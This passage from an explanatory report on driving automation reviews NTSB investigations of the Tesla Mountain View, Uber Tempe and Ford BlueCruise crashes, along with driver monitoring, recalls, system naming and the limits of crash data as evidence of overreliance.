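The effect of driverless taxis on a city's crashes also depends on how far they drive without passengers. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, so Waymo drove about 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger. If the crash rate from 2021 to 2024 still held, replacing trips in private cars with driverless taxis would cut crashes per passenger trip by about 40% rather than 68%. Replacing conventional taxis would cut them by more, because those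 taxis also drive miles without passengers.

Passengers don't supervise the cars, but other people still deal with some situations that the software cannot handle alone. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California in that quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The car is equally safe whether a passenger trusts it enough to read or sleep, or nervously watches every junction. Trust can still affect a passenger's own safety in small ways. At least one person was not wearing a seat belt in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample, though people leave their belts off in ordinary taxis too.

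## Crash investigations: when drivers rely on automation too much

Field studies show that drivers pay less attention to partial automation over several weeks. Crash investigations show what can happen when the automation then makes a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected road crashes, using data from cars and phones when it can recover them. It names a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order carmakers to make them.

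### Mountain View: a car that steered out of its lane

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, had been on for almost 19 minutes. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

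| Time before impact | Distance | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Steered left, into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit lane | No hands detected on the wheel |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | Lost the vehicle it had been following and sped up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set | No steering or braking |
| 0 s | 0 m | Hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph | No steering or braking |

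The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, because Tesla had not designed its collision warning and automatic braking systems to detect the crash cushion in front of the barrier. The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car turned. One of the painted lines was badly worn, and Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of the lane or picked up a stronger line to the left.

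A game was open on the driver's phone, and the phone's data use matched online play. Investigators could not tell from the phone's logs whether he was holding it, but they found that he had played during the same commute every day that week.

Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. When the car was following another on a motorway, the system gave a warning only after three minutes without such forces. It gave no warnings in the last 15 minutes before the crash, although the driver's hands left the wheel several times for more than ten seconds.

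The NTSB named two probable causes, which were that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and that the driver did not respond. It attributed his failure to respond to distraction, probably from the game, and "overreliance" on the system. It added that the car's poor monitoring of the driver had made it easier for him to become complacent. Another driver had hit the crash cushion at more than 75 mph 11 days earlier and survived, but nobody had repaired it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

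He also knew about the fault. Four days before the crash he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records contain two similar swerves, apparently at the same junction, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. He does not seem to have simply believed that Autopilot would cope. He may have distrusted it at that junction but been too absorbed in the game to notice that he had reached it.

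### Tempe: a test car and its supervisor

Five days earlier, one of Uber's test vehicles had killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system that was still in development (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and step in when the system made a mistake, so her role resembled that of a driver using partial automation.

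The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path incorrectly. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it detected that she was moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

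The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Bus & Motorcoach News' *plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and no adequate means of dealing with their "automation complacency".

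Marc Green, a human factors expert, objects to that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine completions of the test route, and that "automation complacency" is folk psychology that places the fault in the operator's head. Bainbridge's account of monitoring supports the first point, but less well for an operator who brought her own entertainment, since people can stop watching a show more easily than they can stop their attention from drifting. But Uber could have foreseen both problems and was better placed than the operator to redesign the job.

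### Two BlueCruise crashes in 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. Two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles within nine days of each other. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both. In each crash, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

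In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. An attentive driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 metres away, 12 seconds before the crash. The Ford gave its driver two warnings to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the car's central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB says in one passage that he looked ahead for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds during that time, and in another that he did so for about one second.

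In Philadelphia on 3 March, a Ford doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a car whose driver had stopped to help another motorist. Both men died. The camera monitoring the Ford driver registered her gaze as on the road for the last five seconds, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows an object resembling a phone in her left hand, above the steering wheel. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired.

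In both cars the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds. It gave a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, watching the road 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would cover about 160 metres between glances. A limit on total time looking away, like the one in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, would catch this driver but not one who holds a phone in line with the road.

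The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. For the Philadelphia crash, it also blamed alcohol, probable phone use and speeding, and criticized Ford for letting the system run so far above the speed limit.

### What investigators observed and what they inferred

| Crash | Hands | Gaze | Phone or screen | What the NTSB inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View | None detected in the last 6 seconds | No record | Game open on phone | Distraction, overreliance, complacency |
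| Tempe | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact | Distracted by phone throughout the trip | Television show on phone | Complacency that Uber had failed to address |
| San Antonio | No evasive steering | Mostly on the central screen | Directions to a charging station | Distraction, overreliance |
| Philadelphia | Holding an object like a phone | Towards the windscreen | No call or text at the time | Impairment, distraction, overreliance |

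None of the observations measures trust. The Tesla driver died and the San Antonio driver declined an interview through his lawyer, so neither can have rated their trust for investigators, even in hindsight. The NTSB did not manage to interview the Philadelphia driver either.

The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it is not designed. This definition describes behaviour, and is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. But the NTSB also writes that the drivers' distraction stemmed from overreliance, which treats overreliance as a cause. If overreliance means failing to monitor the system, it cannot also explain why a driver failed to monitor it. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about labels that pass for explanations seems fair here.

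Distraction is also common without automation. The NTSB cites a national estimate that 9.7% of US drivers were using a phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018, when few cars could steer themselves. The Philadelphia driver might have held her phone above the wheel in a car without automation too, especially after drinking.

The case for overreliance is strongest in the San Antonio crash. The driver twice looked away for at least five seconds, which few people would do at motorway speed if they were steering themselves. He evidently left the driving to the car, so he relied on it in Lee and See's sense. It is less clear that he did so because he trusted it too much. The NTSB's argument rests partly on evidence that he understood the system's limits. But Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, and the owner's manual did not specifically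 mention this. Even a driver who had read the whole manual could have expected the car to brake. His mistake may have come as much from misunderstanding the system as from trusting it too much.

Some of the test-track drivers studied by Victor and colleagues crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, so even a perfect record of where a driver was looking would not settle such questions.

### How often should a driver look?

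In objecting to the word "complacency", Moray and Inagaki argued that operators are complacent only if they check the system less often than an ideal monitor would. Investigators therefore need a standard for how often someone should look before they can say that person looked too seldom. A missed failure is not enough to show complacency, because a person watching several things will sometimes be looking at the wrong one, however sensibly they divide their attention.

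Suppose the driver in the Mountain View crash needed two seconds to notice the swerve and correct it. A glance would then have helped only in the first 3.9 of the 5.9 seconds. A driver who glanced at the road every 3.9 seconds would always catch such a swerve, but one who glanced every 10 seconds would catch 39% of them, and one who glanced every 30 seconds would catch 13%. We cannot tell from the crash alone whether the driver was glancing at the road about every 10 seconds or every 30. The car did not record his gaze, so nobody knows how he had divided his attention over the previous 19 minutes.

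He still watched the road too little at this junction by any reasonable standard. US guidelines for built-in screens allow glances away from the road of up to two seconds, and the NTSB thought he was probably distracted for at least five. Similar swerves appeared on two of the 15 days of driving data that investigators examined, so the chance of another at this junction was also far too high for him to look away. The evidence does not support the same judgement about the rest of his journey, and it does not show that he watched too little because he trusted the system.

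In its Mountain View report, the NTSB cites Moray and Inagaki's paper to support the point that people are poor at monitoring automation. It then refers to the driver's complacency without first applying their test.

### The Autopilot recall and driver monitoring

After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. By early 2020, Tesla was the only one that had not officially replied.

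NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can force a recall. In December 2023, more than two years after the agency opened an investigation, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States. Tesla disputed the agency's analysis but agreed to send out a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

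That weakness comes from treating misuse as something for drivers to manage. A driver who wants to look at a phone has a strong reason to turn off a feature that gives repeated reminders, just as other drivers turn off speed warnings.

European rules have long been stricter than American ones. In its Mountain View report, the NTSB describes a United Nations regulation that requires a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel and an audible one within 30. Tesla said its European cars complied. At the time, its American cars could allow three minutes without hands on the wheel. Since July 2026, the European Union has also required every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

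The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its BlueCruise findings in March 2026. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that limits disengagement and misuse. It asked Ford for monitoring that detects repeated short distractions and can distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in front of it.

Other measures rely less on the driver. The NTSB asked Ford to disable BlueCruise when automatic emergency braking is off, and to limit speeding. A US rule due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 will require automatic emergency braking that avoids stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph and still brakes at higher speeds, even if it can't prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39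 mph. In one study the NTSB cites, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact was 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

### Names that promise too much

A system's name can make people expect too much or too little of it. In 2020, Eric Teoh of IIHS published a survey in which about 2,000 US drivers judged what would be safe with five Level 2 systems, knowing only their names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. One of the others was Cadillac's Super Cruise, which did allow hands-free driving on some motorways.

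In a 2020 experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, researchers described the same system to two groups, calling it "AutonoDrive" for one and "DriveAssist" for the other. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system and was more willing to do other things while using it. The researchers also stressed the system's abilities to one group and its limits to the other, so the name may account for only part of the difference.

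The US safety regulator NHTSA wrote in 2024 that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the automation too much. Since 2023, California has banned carmakers from naming or marketing a partially automated system in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading. The department announced in February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars there. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". China's industry ministry told carmakers in 2025 to stop advertising driver assistance as autonomous driving.

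Better names should help buyers who know nothing else about a car, but they probably matter less after months of driving it. The Mountain View driver had watched videos about Autopilot and had seen it fail, and the name "BlueCruise" hardly suggests a car that needs no driver.

### The crashes that investigators do not see

Crash reports are good evidence that misuse of automation can kill, but they don't reliably show how often it happens, and they contain almost nothing about disuse.

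Part of the reason is how authorities collect the reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Crashes in which the driver never turned the system on do not appear in these records, even if the system would have prevented them. Similarly, if a driver switches off emergency braking and runs into the car ahead, the police will probably record an ordinary rear-end collision.

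The records of misuse are incomplete too. The NTSB reports that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, but without a count of the miles driven, we can't tell from that number whether BlueCruise is dangerous. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gives a similar figure for Uber, whose cars had 37 crashes and other incidents, most of them minor, in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death.

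A count of crashes with an automated system on doesn't show whether the system prevents crashes or causes them. Suppose drivers have 30 crashes in 100 million miles with a system on. If they would have had 40 in the same miles without it, the system prevents 10 crashes, but if they would have had 20, it causes 10. Investigators could write the same 30 reports in either case, each accurately describing a driver who failed to watch the road.

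Crash investigations also tend to leave out attentive drivers, because a driver who catches the automation's mistake in time usually doesn't crash. This limits what can be concluded from the NTSB's finding that driver disengagement was critical in all four Autopilot crashes it examined between 2016 and 2019. Only because the Mountain View driver later died did it become known that he had corrected the car twice before.

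The Tempe crash is a rare case with evidence of what unused safety equipment might have done. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in its test car and relied on the operator instead. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with the braking system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. Uber chose to leave the system off, so the case is not evidence about drivers' distrust. But it took this much work to find out whether an unused system would have prevented a crash, and few investigators would do that after an ordinary collision.
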